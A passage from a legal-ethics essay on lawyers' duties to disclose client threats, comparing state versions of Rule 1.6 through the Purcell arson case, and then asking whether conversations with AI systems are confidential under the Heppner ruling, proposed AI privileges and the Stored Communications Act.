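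Asking for advice does not automatically protect a lawyer, either. The court counted Dickison's phone calls in her favour, whereas Ferguson cited Mecca's conversations with other lawyers as a sign that he knew disclosure was improper. This is partly because the bar told Dickison she could go ahead, while Mecca reportedly acted against its advice. If the bar's advice had bound Mecca and the children had been alive, they might have died because an office that had never met McClure was cautious. Leaving the decision to the lawyer avoids that danger, but it also lets a lawyer who badly wants to disclose, or to keep a paying client, ask for advice and ignore it.

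An adviser can still notice what the lawyer has failed to find out. Someone less caught up in the search for the children might have asked Mecca what McClure had actually said about them, and whether McClure understood how the map could damage his defence. The most useful advice on Monday night would probably have been to go back to the jail and ask McClure whether the children were dead.

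## An arson threat and the states' choice between may and must

Christopher Mecca's phone call led deputies to two dead children, and the prosecution used what the deputies found to convict Mecca's client. Ten years later Jeffrey Purcell, a lawyer in Boston, warned the police that a client might set fire to an apartment building. Massachusetts allowed the warning but did not require it. The prosecutor then tried to make Purcell testify against the client.

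### The tenant and the gasoline

Purcell worked for Greater Boston Legal Services, which represents people with low incomes in civil cases. On 21 June 1994 Joseph Tyree consulted him about an eviction. Tyree had lost his job as the maintenance man in the building where he lived, and a court had ordered him to leave his apartment. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion in *Purcell v. District Attorney for Suffolk District* (1997), Purcell decided "after extensive deliberation" to tell a police lieutenant that Tyree had threatened to burn the building down.

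The next day constables went with police officers to evict Tyree. They found containers of gasoline and several bottles with wicks attached. Someone had disconnected the smoke detectors and poured gasoline on a hallway floor. The police arrested Tyree, who later faced trial for attempted arson.

Nobody disputed that Purcell had followed the professional rules. Massachusetts still used the older Model Code, which let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit a crime and whatever information was necessary to prevent it. The exception covered any crime, but the lawyer had to know of the intention. A replacement rule, then awaiting the court's approval, would let a lawyer act on a reasonable belief, but only if the crime threatened serious harm to people, finances or property. Either version would have allowed Purcell to warn the police.

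In August 1995 the prosecutor subpoenaed Purcell to testify about what Tyree had told him. A judge blocked the subpoena, and the jurors at the trial could not agree on a verdict. The prosecutor planned a second trial and tried again to get Purcell's testimony. A different judge ordered Purcell to testify, and he took the dispute to the state's highest court, which ruled in January 1997.

### Why the prosecutor could not use the conversation

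Chief Justice Wilkins first distinguished the duty of confidentiality from attorney-client privilege. The professional rules had allowed Purcell to warn the police, but whether a jury could hear his evidence depended on the privilege, which belonged to Tyree.

The prosecutor argued that, under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege did not protect talk of a future crime. Wilkins read the exception as applying only if the client seeks the lawyer's help with a crime, for instance by asking how to burn a building without leaving evidence. A client who asks for advice about an eviction and says in the same conversation that he will burn the place down has not sought help with the arson. The prosecutor had to prove that the exception probably applied, and the evidence did not show that Tyree had consulted Purcell to further an arson.

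The prosecutor also suggested that the privilege had never covered the threat, because Tyree did not need to mention arson to get advice about his apartment. Massachusetts courts usually read the privilege narrowly, as the state's *Guide to Evidence* notes, but Wilkins refused to do so here. A narrow reading would have left a gap in the privilege for statements that neither sought help with a crime nor strictly served the request for legal advice, and he thought this gap "would make no sense". A lawyer who hears about a planned crime may be able to talk the client out of it and, if that fails, can warn someone.

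Wilkins also considered how lawyers would react if prosecutors could use their warnings. Some would stay silent to avoid helping to convict their own clients. Others might tell clients at the first meeting that certain statements would not stay secret, and those clients would then keep their plans to themselves. Either way, fewer threats would reach the police. Even a judge's private review of the conversation could have this effect, so Wilkins told judges to consider whether such a review would serve the public interest.

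In the end Purcell did not have to testify. Susan Martyn, a law professor, welcomed the ruling because it let a lawyer save lives without being used to convict the client.

The ruling deprived prosecutors of evidence they could have used. The first jury had failed to reach a verdict, and Purcell's account could have linked Tyree directly to the gasoline in the hallway. But Purcell's warning gave the police a chance to prevent a fire, and his testimony could only have helped to punish the attempt. Requiring such testimony probably does more harm than good if it discourages even a few warnings like his.

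This argument is harder to accept when the threat itself is the crime. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *In re Grand Jury Investigation* (2009), a father lost a ruling in a child protection case. Two nights later, between 1:08 and 1:24 a.m., he left six messages on his lawyer's answering machine. He indicated that he knew where the judge lived and that she had two children, and he spoke of people who needed "to be exterminated with prejudice". The lawyer erased the messages. Over the following week he saw the client grow angrier, asked to withdraw from the case and told the judge about the threats.

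Prosecutors wanted the lawyer's evidence for a grand jury. A lower court judge ordered him to appear, reasoning that nobody leaves messages like these to obtain legal services. The high court disagreed and held that the privilege covered the messages. It wrote that clients need room to vent their frustration with the courts, and that venting can lead to a useful talk about their legal options. It also refused to have judges decide, message by message, whether a threat was relevant enough to the legal work, because clients could not rely on such an uncertain privilege.

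Tyree at least made his threat while getting advice about an eviction, so the 2009 decision takes a much broader view of what counts as a legal consultation. Without the recordings, prosecutors may also have had little evidence. But they knew about the messages only because the lawyer had chosen to protect the judge.

A client has a lot to lose from such testimony. In *Moore v. US* (D.C. Courts, 2022), Moore had made hostile remarks about a prosecutor to his own lawyer in two private conversations outside a courtroom. The government called the lawyer as a witness in a separate case. Based on the lawyer's testimony, Moore received eight years in federal prison for threatening a public official and obstructing justice. He argued on appeal that the testimony had violated his privilege.

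Wilkins was reasoning about a permissive exception, and he stressed that Purcell had no duty to speak. Under a mandatory exception, a lawyer must warn whatever happens to the client afterwards, so protecting the conversation does less to encourage warnings. Clients might still stop confiding in their lawyers, and that risk might be greater than under a permissive exception.

### An arson and a fraud in eight states

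Suppose a tenant tells his lawyer that he will set fire to an occupied apartment building tonight, and the lawyer reasonably believes him. In a separate matter, the leasing company from the earlier loan example is about to collect its last $2 million on forged leases, a fraud that is also a crime. The lawyer who vouched for the leases in good faith cannot persuade the company to stop. The table shows what each state's version of Rule 1.6 allows or requires a lawyer to disclose in each case.

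| Rule | The arson | The loan fraud |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Model Rule | May | May, because the client used the lawyer's services |
| North Dakota | Must | May, on the same condition |
| Illinois | Must | May, for any crime by the client |
| Iowa | Must, because the deaths would be imminent | May, if the client used the lawyer's services |
| Florida | Must | Must, for any crime by the client |
| New Jersey | Must, to the proper authorities | Must |
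| Massachusetts | May | May, even if the client did not use the lawyer's services |
| California | May, after certain steps with the client | No exception |
| Rhode Island | May, because the client plans a crime and the deaths would be imminent | No exception |

In every state in the table, the lawyer may warn someone about the arson. For the fraud, the rules range from a duty to speak in New Jersey to a duty to stay silent in California. In Rhode Island and California, the bank's best hope is that the lawyer resigns and disowns the letter about the leases.

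North Dakota has kept the ABA's categories almost intact but sorted them into two paragraphs. The North Dakota Courts explain in their comment that the rule "recognizes the overriding value of life and physical integrity", so a lawyer "is required" to disclose what is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The other exceptions, including fraud and legal advice, are in a separate paragraph that begins with "may". In Iowa, a lawyer must disclose if death or serious injury is imminent, and may disclose if it is reasonably certain but not imminent. Vermont also uses "must" for crimes likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

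California long had no written exception. Its statute on lawyers' duties required them to keep a client's secrets at every peril to themselves. The American Inns of Court (2005), an association of lawyers and judges, described an amendment that permits disclosure to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily injury. Before disclosing, a lawyer must try in good faith, if reasonable in the circumstances, to persuade the client to abandon the crime or prevent the harm. The lawyer must also tell the client, at an appropriate time, that the lawyer can reveal the information or has decided to.

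The ABA's comment also recommends persuasion, "where practicable", but California made it part of the rule. The requirement to notify the client goes further than the ABA's text. Notice is fair to a client who can still change his mind, but it might lead Tyree to start the fire early. That is presumably why the rule excuses lawyers from giving notice when it would be unreasonable.

A state that requires disclosure does not necessarily have a broader exception than one that only permits it. New Jersey requires lawyers to disclose frauds that a California lawyer would have to keep secret, but the duty depends on someone committing a criminal, illegal or fraudulent act. A New Jersey lawyer who knew about David Spaulding's aneurysm would probably find no such act. In Florida, where the duty extends to preventing a death from any cause, the lawyer would have to tell him.

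Some permissive exceptions are very broad. *Ethically Speaking*, a column for Wyoming lawyers, describes a rule that let them reveal information to prevent any criminal act by a client, however minor. New York's older code similarly covered any crime a client intended. When the state bar proposed the ABA's exception for death and bodily harm, New York Legal Ethics' *NYSBA Proposed Rules of Professional Conduct* noted that the existing code had no counterpart to it. A New York lawyer could therefore reveal a client's plan to shoplift, but had no matching permission to reveal a danger to someone's life that involved no crime by the client, such as a stranger's aneurysm.

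Counts of the states that allow or require disclosure go out of date quickly. In 1997, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms, found that 31 American jurisdictions allowed or required a lawyer to reveal a client's intention to commit any crime. Only four states required lawyers to disclose a planned criminal fraud, while 38 permitted it.

### What a lawyer who "may" speak is free to do

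The plainest reading of "may" is that the lawyer can disclose or stay silent without violating the rule. The ABA's comment lists factors that the lawyer "may consider" but does not have to, so a disciplinary board could not punish Purcell for silence even if he had chosen it at random.

A rule that says a lawyer "may" disclose a client's threat gives him a reason to stay silent, because a board can still punish him for disclosing without reasonable grounds. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that the board would find the threat serious enough to meet the rule, and a 30% chance that it would call his fear unreasonable. Under "may", he risks discipline only if he discloses, and that risk is 30%. Under "must", disclosing carries the same risk, but staying silent carries a 70% risk. A lawyer who cared only about his licence would therefore stay silent under "may" and disclose under "must".

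The example shows how a rule that appears to give lawyers a choice can make cautious ones more likely to stay silent. It is oversimplified, though, because a board might decide that a lawyer who was really unsure had acted reasonably whether or not they disclosed the threat.

Not all lawyers calculate like this. *Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism* (Luban, 2011), a tribute to the legal scholar who ran the survey on client confidentiality in New York, describes his last article, which compared lawyers with baseball players during the sport's steroid scandals. Some players took the drugs without apparent qualms. Others abstained because they feared getting caught, worried about their reputations or valued obeying the rules, and some followed rules without thinking about it. Zacharias added another type for lawyers, the "moral cheater", who breaks a rule when morality seems to demand it. Staples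 Hughes, who testified to his dead client's confession despite a judge's warning, would fit this description.

Zacharias concluded that a rule nobody enforces can still influence most of these people. Under a permissive exception, lawyers are expected to make a judgement that isn't self-interested, and Luban reports that Zacharias and his co-author Bruce Green called the faculty they use to make it "professional conscience". On this reading, a lawyer who stays silent about an arson to protect a fee has misused the discretion, although no board can punish him for it. This seems closer to what the drafters wanted, since they would hardly have listed factors for a choice they regarded as a matter of taste.

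Lawyers exercise this discretion separately, so one of Purcell's colleagues might have kept Tyree's secret. Copies of one AI model, given the same instructions, would tend to make the same choice in every similar conversation. For an AI, a "may" would therefore work as a general policy, and the people who trained and instructed the model would have chosen that policy, even if they didn't mean to.

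Green and Zacharias (2006), in *Permissive Rules of Professional Conduct*, asked how much other lawmakers should defer to a rule that says lawyers "may" do something. When the SEC was considering mandatory reporting after Enron, the ABA argued that the SEC should defer to the moral judgement behind the ABA's permissive exceptions. Green and Zacharias doubted that it should, because a rule can be permissive for many reasons, and only some of them justify deference.

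The drafters might have chosen "may" because they believed a conscientious lawyer could reasonably take either course, because they thought the lawyer usually ought to speak but didn't want to end the career of one who doesn't, or because they couldn't agree on anything stronger. The last explanation is at least plausible for the fraud exceptions, which the ABA's delegates only narrowly approved. If the first explanation is right, a legislature has a reason to leave lawyers the choice. But if the drafters merely preferred not to use professional discipline, a legislature could still impose the duty by other means.

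Green and Zacharias also warn that the codes may restrict discretion more than they first appear to. Rule 4.1(b), for example, turns some permissions into duties, and a statute can do the same. Texas requires lawyers to report suspected child abuse even if they learn of it from a client, a duty that does not appear in the confidentiality rule.

### The case for "must"

A client who tells a lawyer about a plan to burn a building can predict what the lawyer will do if disclosure is mandatory, at least when the threat is clear. If disclosure is optional, that depends on the individual lawyer's conscience. If a closed list is meant to let people know in advance when their agent will speak, making disclosure optional loses part of that benefit.

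Potential victims are also safer if their protection does not depend on the lawyer's courage. Lawyers who report clients risk losing the client, the fee and the goodwill of colleagues. If reporting is mandatory, a lawyer can explain to the leasing company and to colleagues that the rule leaves no alternative. The company cannot avoid the rule by switching to another lawyer in the same state, unless that lawyer is willing to break it.

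Freedman (1984), one of the strongest defenders of confidentiality, wanted a duty of this kind. In *Lawyer Client Confidences Under ABA Model Rules*, he objected that the ABA's original exceptions treated collecting a fee as equal to saving a life, and called the result "a grotesque caricature of an ethical profession". He argued that each exception should depend on why confidentiality exists, how valuable the competing interest is and whether other means could protect it. Under those tests, a lawyer should have to disclose information only when necessary to save a human life, which made his list of exceptions shorter than the ABA's but more demanding.

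Burt argues in *Conflict and Trust Between Attorney and Client* that stricter duties to disclose might increase trust. He believes that lawyers and clients already mistrust each other and have practical reasons not to admit it. A strict duty might force them to discuss this mistrust honestly, which could improve professional relationships in general, even though some lawyers would lose a particular client's trust.

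Wilkins made nearly the opposite prediction in Purcell's case. He expected that clients who heard about the limits of confidentiality would hide the plans their lawyers most needed to know about. Both predictions are plausible and may be true of different clients. A leasing company's directors might welcome a frank explanation of what their lawyer can keep secret. A man with gasoline in his hallway would probably stop talking, and his reaction matters more for preventing deaths.

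### The case for "may"

The argument for discretion is that cases differ in ways a rule's drafter can't fully anticipate. A lawyer may be fairly confident that a client means what he says, or may have heard the same empty threat every week for a year. The victim may already know about the danger. A warning may put the client's own life at risk, as Jamie Kunz feared it would in Alton Logan's case. A duty to disclose would require the same response in all these cases once they crossed the threshold.

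The mandatory rules themselves address much of this concern. North Dakota requires only the disclosure that is reasonably necessary, and under its comment, lawyers should still try persuasion first where practicable. If Purcell had persuaded Tyree to hand over the gasoline and spend the week with relatives, he might have had nothing left to report. An empty threat also would not make anyone's death reasonably certain. Disclosure becomes mandatory only once the lawyer has decided that the client is serious and that a warning is needed.

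There seem to be few good reasons for silence at that point. The factors in the ABA's comment suit cases of fraud better than arson threats. A lawyer who helped arrange a loan may have a special responsibility to the bank, and a client's desperate finances may partly excuse a false statement. Neither counts for much against the lives of people asleep in an apartment building. North Dakota's comment applies these factors only to its permissive exceptions, which seems right.

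Liability is a more serious objection. Lawyers fear that if the professional rules require a warning, a victim's family will sue the lawyer who failed to give one. Psychotherapists already face such claims. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. As of 1998, no reported decision had held a lawyer liable to a third person for failing to prevent a death, although a substantial number of states required disclosure. A court in Washington state had remarked that a lawyer might be liable in a suitable case. The risk to lawyers therefore looks smaller than they feared, but lawyers who overestimate it could report threats unnecessarily.

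A duty to disclose can also discourage lawyers from asking questions. A lawyer who dreads reporting a client may avoid the question that would turn a suspicion into a reasonable belief, much as Mecca avoided asking whether the children were dead. If the rule said "may", the same lawyer could ask safely, because the answer would not oblige him to do anything. This is probably the best argument against a broad duty, and it is strongest for fraud, where a lawyer can avoid looking at the title documents for months.

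Iowa's division therefore seems better than applying either "may" or "must" to every harm. When a death is imminent, the lawyer has little time to persuade the client, and the remaining reasons for silence are weak. When the danger is years away, the lawyer can gather facts, consult a colleague and press the client to act. The case for "may" is stronger still for financial losses, provided that the rules include an exception for them.

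### What the surveys found

Defenders of both wordings predict how people will behave, so evidence ought to help. Zacharias published one of the first studies of the subject in 1989. He surveyed lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, asking what lawyers told their clients about confidentiality and its exceptions, and whether the exceptions led clients to hold anything back.

Cramton and Knowles cited confusion about the rules, and Luban reports that lawyers also seldom explained the limits of confidentiality accurately. Clients confided in their lawyers because they trusted them as professionals, not because of the rules. If that is true generally, changing "may" to "must" would silence few clients, because most would not notice the change. It would also add little of the predictability that supporters of "must" value, because clients cannot plan around a rule that nobody has explained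 to them.

Zacharias was right not to think he had refuted the usual argument for secrecy. People may trust lawyers partly because lawyers have a reputation for keeping secrets, which the rules help to maintain. A client who has never read an exception may still hear that lawyers in his town call the police. Tompkins County, which surrounds the small university city of Ithaca, may also differ from places where more people distrust the courts. Clients have already gone to a lawyer, so asking them reveals little about people who stayed away.

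Leslie Levin's 1994 survey covered lawyers in New Jersey, who must report a client's crime if it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Miller's figures on clients who never committed the crimes their lawyers expected come from this survey. Of the 67 lawyers, 52 (78%) had at least one such client.

That finding counts against a broad duty, because a lawyer who reported every client he believed would have reported many who harmed nobody. But the 78% figure counts lawyers, so it does not show what share of their predictions were wrong. One lawyer could have had a client who carried out a threat and another who did not. The lawyer may also have talked some clients out of their plans, which would be a success rather than a false alarm. New Jersey's threshold also makes errors inevitable. If each of ten clients has a 60% chance of carrying out a threat, the lawyer may reasonably call all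 ten crimes likely, and about four of them will not happen.

Both surveys rely on self-reports. New Jersey lawyers who had kept quiet about a dangerous client had a reason to hide it, even in a confidential questionnaire, because they had broken the rules. Lawyers in a permissive state would have had less reason to hide their silence. Comparing how often the two groups reported staying silent could therefore make the mandatory rule look more effective than it was.

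Neither survey can show whether "must" produces more warnings than "may", because each covered lawyers in only one state. A better study would count disclosures before and after a state changed its wording and compare them with those in a neighbouring state that kept its rule. It would also need to count the threats lawyers heard, since disclosures could fall because lawyers had become more discreet or because clients had stopped telling them things. Threats like Tyree's are rare enough that even a large state might take many years to produce enough cases.

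## Whether chats with an AI system are confidential: United States v. Heppner and the disclosure statutes

The exceptions in Rule 1.6(b) matter only because a lawyer has a duty to keep a client's information confidential. It is much less clear that anyone owes such a duty to a person who confides in an AI system. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with an AI system. His ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which is a rule of evidence, and did not settle whether the provider must keep its users' secrets. The closest thing to such a duty is in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute with its own list of exceptions.

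### Heppner's conversations with Claude

Bradley Heppner was an executive of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company. Prosecutors charged him in October 2025 with defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Rakoff (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that Heppner already knew he was the target of the investigation when he had these conversations. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, but he had used it to write reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make about the facts and the law.

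Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege for three reasons. He had typed in things he had learned from them, had made the documents to get their advice, and had later shared the contents with them. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim at a hearing on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. He believed that no court in the country had decided the question before.

Privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are confidential and made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of these three elements, and perhaps all of them. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. He added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline.

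He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena.

Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. But Heppner had acted on his own, so the answer depended on whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards could not make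 them privileged. If Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege in it, just as if he had told any other outsider.

The finding on confidentiality goes too far if it rests only on Anthropic's right to disclose. Lawyers may also disclose secrets, in seven listed circumstances, and courts still treat conversations with them as confidential. A better reason to treat AI chats differently is that a state's highest court sets the lawyer's exceptions and keeps them narrow, while Anthropic wrote its own terms, could change them, and allowed itself to use customers' conversations to improve its product.

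Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) objected in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that under the ruling, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. This may overstate the ruling's effect, since an interpreter is a classic example of someone whose help does not destroy the privilege. But Rakoff's remark about typing in a lawyer's advice makes the worry reasonable.

### Rulings that protected chats

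Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which stops the other side from obtaining material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it covers only what lawyers or their agents prepare. Heppner's lawyers had conceded that his documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, although the documents affected that strategy later.

Other courts have protected chats under this doctrine, mainly for people without a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a plaintiff who represented herself had not given up protection by using AI. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* that the judge treated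 the chats as the plaintiff's own thought process.

A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* describes two more rulings. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court followed *Morgan* and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the account materials of a defendant without a lawyer. Another court, applying Texas's broad work-product rule, protected most but not all of the chats before it.

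These decisions conflict with Rakoff's less than they appear to. A person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's work, whereas Heppner had lawyers who could have prepared the same reports under full protection. A rule about what opponents may demand in a lawsuit also does not necessarily stop a search. In June 2026, another judge in Rakoff's court refused to block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations (*United States v. Kim*).

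### The argument over an AI privilege

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in June 2025 that the law might need an "AI privilege", because talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by the law professors Roth and Wexler, makes the more modest argument that the existing attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with chatbots and that courts should apply it before inventing a new one.

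They rely mainly on *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court held that privilege could cover a client's conversations with him if his help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer. It compared him to an interpreter, and said it made no real difference whether the lawyer sent the client to the interpreter or the client brought one along. Roth and Wexler therefore argue that Rakoff should have asked whether Heppner needed Claude to get legal help from his lawyers, and put less weight on who decided to use it.

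Under this test, a tenant who speaks little English would have a good claim if she used a chatbot to organize a year of disputes with her landlord before a twenty-minute appointment with a legal aid lawyer. A client who asks a chatbot for a second opinion out of curiosity usually would not, because some courts require the outsider's help to be nearly indispensable. Roth and Wexler admit that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

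Roth and Wexler are most concerned about people whose lawyers have too little time for them, or who have no lawyer. Public defenders in San Francisco recently risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. A client whose lawyer is that overloaded might reasonably think the lawyer cannot do enough research alone. Applying *Kovel* to that client's use of a chatbot stretches the case, because the accountant in *Kovel* supplied a skill the lawyer lacked, while the chatbot would mainly supply time. They reply that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting.

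They also reject the idea that training on users' conversations automatically destroys confidentiality. Under the law, a client must take reasonable steps to keep a secret but need not study the technical fine print of an online service. This test seems fairer than Rakoff's for ordinary users, though it is less persuasive for an executive facing a major fraud prosecution.

Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege*, quoted in the Heppner ruling, opposes a separate privilege for AI. Robbins argues that privileges hide relevant evidence, so courts should recognise one only when a valuable human relationship needs secrecy and the person who hears the secret has an enforceable duty to keep it. An AI system has no licence to lose, and a provider can rewrite its privacy promises. Nobody proposes a privilege for calculators just because they do some of an accountant's work. Robbins also fears that companies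 would pass awkward documents through a chatbot to hide them from courts, and that providers would use the privilege to avoid scrutiny of their own systems.

He would prefer a statute on confidentiality for sensitive uses such as mental health support. It would limit how long providers could keep conversations and what they could do with them, and regulators could enforce it. This is a good proposal, but it weakens part of his case against privilege, because an enforceable duty of secrecy would supply one of the elements he finds missing. His objection that no human relationship exists would remain, but that depends more on whether one thinks privilege protects relationships or the frankness they make possible.

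The two sides treat danger to other people differently. Roth and Wexler would keep the existing exception for conversations that further a crime or fraud, but they name no exception for danger to others. In Jeffrey Purcell's case, the Massachusetts court held that the crime-fraud exception does not cover a client who mentions a planned arson while asking about an eviction. If a tenant made the same threat to a chatbot while preparing to see his lawyer, Roth and Wexler's approach might keep the threat from being used as evidence.

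That is less alarming than it sounds, because a privilege alone would not stop the provider from warning the police, just as it did not stop Purcell. An exception for danger belongs in the duty of confidentiality, which is where Robbins puts it. His statute would let a provider disclose a conversation in a few life-threatening situations, overseen by a judge. The judge could correct a provider that misread a joke or a piece of fiction. But Purcell's warning came the day before the eviction, and a provider that had to find a judge first might act too late. Robbins's statute would need to let providers disclose immediately in the most urgent cases and explain themselves to a judge afterwards.

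### The Stored Communications Act

Congress may already have given AI providers a duty of confidentiality. Under section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, a provider generally may not "knowingly" divulge the contents of stored communications to "any person or entity". Like Rule 1.6, the section sets out a broad prohibition and then lists exceptions. For example, a provider may disclose a message with the user's consent or in an emergency.

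The list has no exception for ordinary civil lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) describes a 2010 case in which a court held that Facebook and MySpace could not hand over private messages in response to a civil subpoena. The Act does not protect the user in the same way, so someone who sues a former employer may still have to download her own chats and give them to the employer's lawyers.

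Whether the Act applies to chatbots depends on two definitions from 1986. One covers services that let users "send or receive wire or electronic communications", such as email, and the other covers services that offer the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot appears to fit both, since it carries prompts and answers over the internet and keeps a history of them. But the definitions are difficult to apply because the user is not writing to another person.

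Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that this does not matter. For more than twenty years, courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the "contents" of communications. She cites two other specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who use the Act's legislative history to reach the same conclusion about prompts.

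The government seems to agree, at least when seeking data. An agent cited the Act as authority when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from his usual form for email.

A May 2026 article in *Colorado Lawyer* described coverage as likely but identified no reported decision on the point. In lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI argued, partly on the basis of the Act, that the killer's ChatGPT conversations should stay sealed. On 3 December, Judge Corley of the federal court in Northern California ordered the release of most of them. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

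AI providers are therefore not clearly covered. Corley was deciding what the public could see in a court file, and found that OpenAI had failed to prove that the Act applied, which is weaker than holding that it never can. Pfefferkorn's argument still seems the better reading of the statute. But if other courts follow Corley, the Act would not forbid providers from disclosing chats or limit their reasons for doing so. Users would have to rely on other privacy laws and on the provider's own promises, and terms of that sort counted against Heppner.

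### The emergency clause beside the lawyers' exception

If the Act applies, its emergency clause is the nearest equivalent to Rule 1.6(b)(1), the lawyers' exception for death and bodily harm. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* quotes the main part of the clause. Both provisions use the word "may", so staying silent violates neither. The rest of the wording differs in several ways.

| | Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Emergency clause |
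|---|---|---|
| Belief | "reasonably believes" | "in good faith, believes" |
| Likelihood | "reasonably certain" | "danger of" |
| Harm | "death or substantial bodily harm" | "death or serious physical injury" |
| Timing | No emergency needed, if the threat already exists | "an emergency" that requires disclosure "without delay" |
| Need | Disclosure is "necessary" to prevent the harm | The emergency "requires" disclosure |
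| Recipient | Anyone, if telling them is necessary | A government body |

"Good faith" is easier to satisfy than "reasonably". The Ninth Circuit asked whether Christopher Mecca had inquired reasonably before deciding that the missing children might be alive. Under a good-faith test, it would mainly have asked whether he honestly believed it. A careless but honest person could pass that test, so the clause protects a provider more than the rule protects a lawyer. A provider that ignored obvious evidence might still have trouble convincing a court that its belief was honest.

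The clause also applies at a lower probability of harm. An aneurysm that "might" rupture, like David Spaulding's, is plainly a "danger of death", but a lawyer would have to rely on the official comment's definition to call the death "reasonably certain". The two descriptions of the harm itself are so similar that they would rarely lead to different results.

The lawyers' exception is broader on timing. The lawyer for the owner of the earthquake-prone office building can very probably warn the tenants. If the owner described the engineer's report to a chatbot instead, the provider would have to decide whether a danger that had existed for years was now an emergency that could not wait. It might honestly conclude that it was, because the earthquake could come tomorrow, but the statute's wording fits this case less well than the lawyers' exception does.

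The 2001 version of the clause was narrower still, requiring a reasonable belief in an "immediate danger", as *Internet Law 2006* (2006) records. Congress later dropped "immediate" and required only good faith instead of a reasonable belief. The ABA dropped "imminent" from its own exception in 2002 but kept the requirement that the lawyer's belief be reasonable.

The limit on who may receive the warning could matter most in practice. Zimmerman's lawyer could now tell Spaulding to see a doctor. A provider that learned of the aneurysm from Zimmerman's chats could use the emergency clause to tell a public authority, but not Spaulding himself. This keeps companies from contacting strangers about their users, which is probably wise, but the first outsider to hear may then be a police officer, even when a doctor would be more useful.

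The clause also contains no instruction for a provider to try persuasion first, a step the comment to Rule 1.6 recommends for lawyers. A lawyer can spend an afternoon talking a client out of arson, but the company's reviewers usually have only a transcript.

### What providers must report

The emergency clause lets providers stay silent, but section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires them to report certain facts about the sexual exploitation of children. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, they must do so "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of those facts. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes them on to the police. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000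 for a smaller one. Van Dort notes that the fines increase with each violation.

According to the summary published with the U.S. Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, providers must report facts that show a likely offence, including child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and online enticement. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning or about to commit such an offence, the provider may report them but does not have to.

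This is nearly the reverse of the lawyers' list, which keeps a client's completed violent crime confidential but allows disclosure to prevent future harm. The difference makes sense for a company that handles files. An abusive image is itself evidence of an offence, and its circulation continues to harm the child, whereas a plan has to be inferred from what someone wrote. A lawyer who reported a client's past offences would also undermine the client's defence, while a provider has no client to defend in court.

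The duty applies only when a provider has "actual knowledge", and the section does not require providers to monitor accounts or search for material. A provider that never looks therefore has much the same excuse as Enron's lawyers. The section defines a provider by the same two kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act, so if chatbots fall outside those definitions, their makers may not have this duty either.

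### Proposals to require reports of violent threats

When Van Dort, a law student at the University of Minnesota, wrote about the subject after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, no comparable US federal duty covered a credible threat to kill someone. Canadian law was similar. Its federal privacy statute for businesses allowed but did not require a company to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency.

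Van Dort proposes a duty, modelled on section 2258A, to report "credible threats of serious imminent harm". Providers could have to send a tipline the content their algorithms had flagged. The tipline would consult a body of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. Because this is an academic proposal and not a bill, it leaves some of the most important words undefined. "Imminent" would make the duty narrower than the present permission, which requires an emergency but not an immediate danger. But a report triggered by an algorithm's flag could reach the tipline before any person had judged the threat credible.

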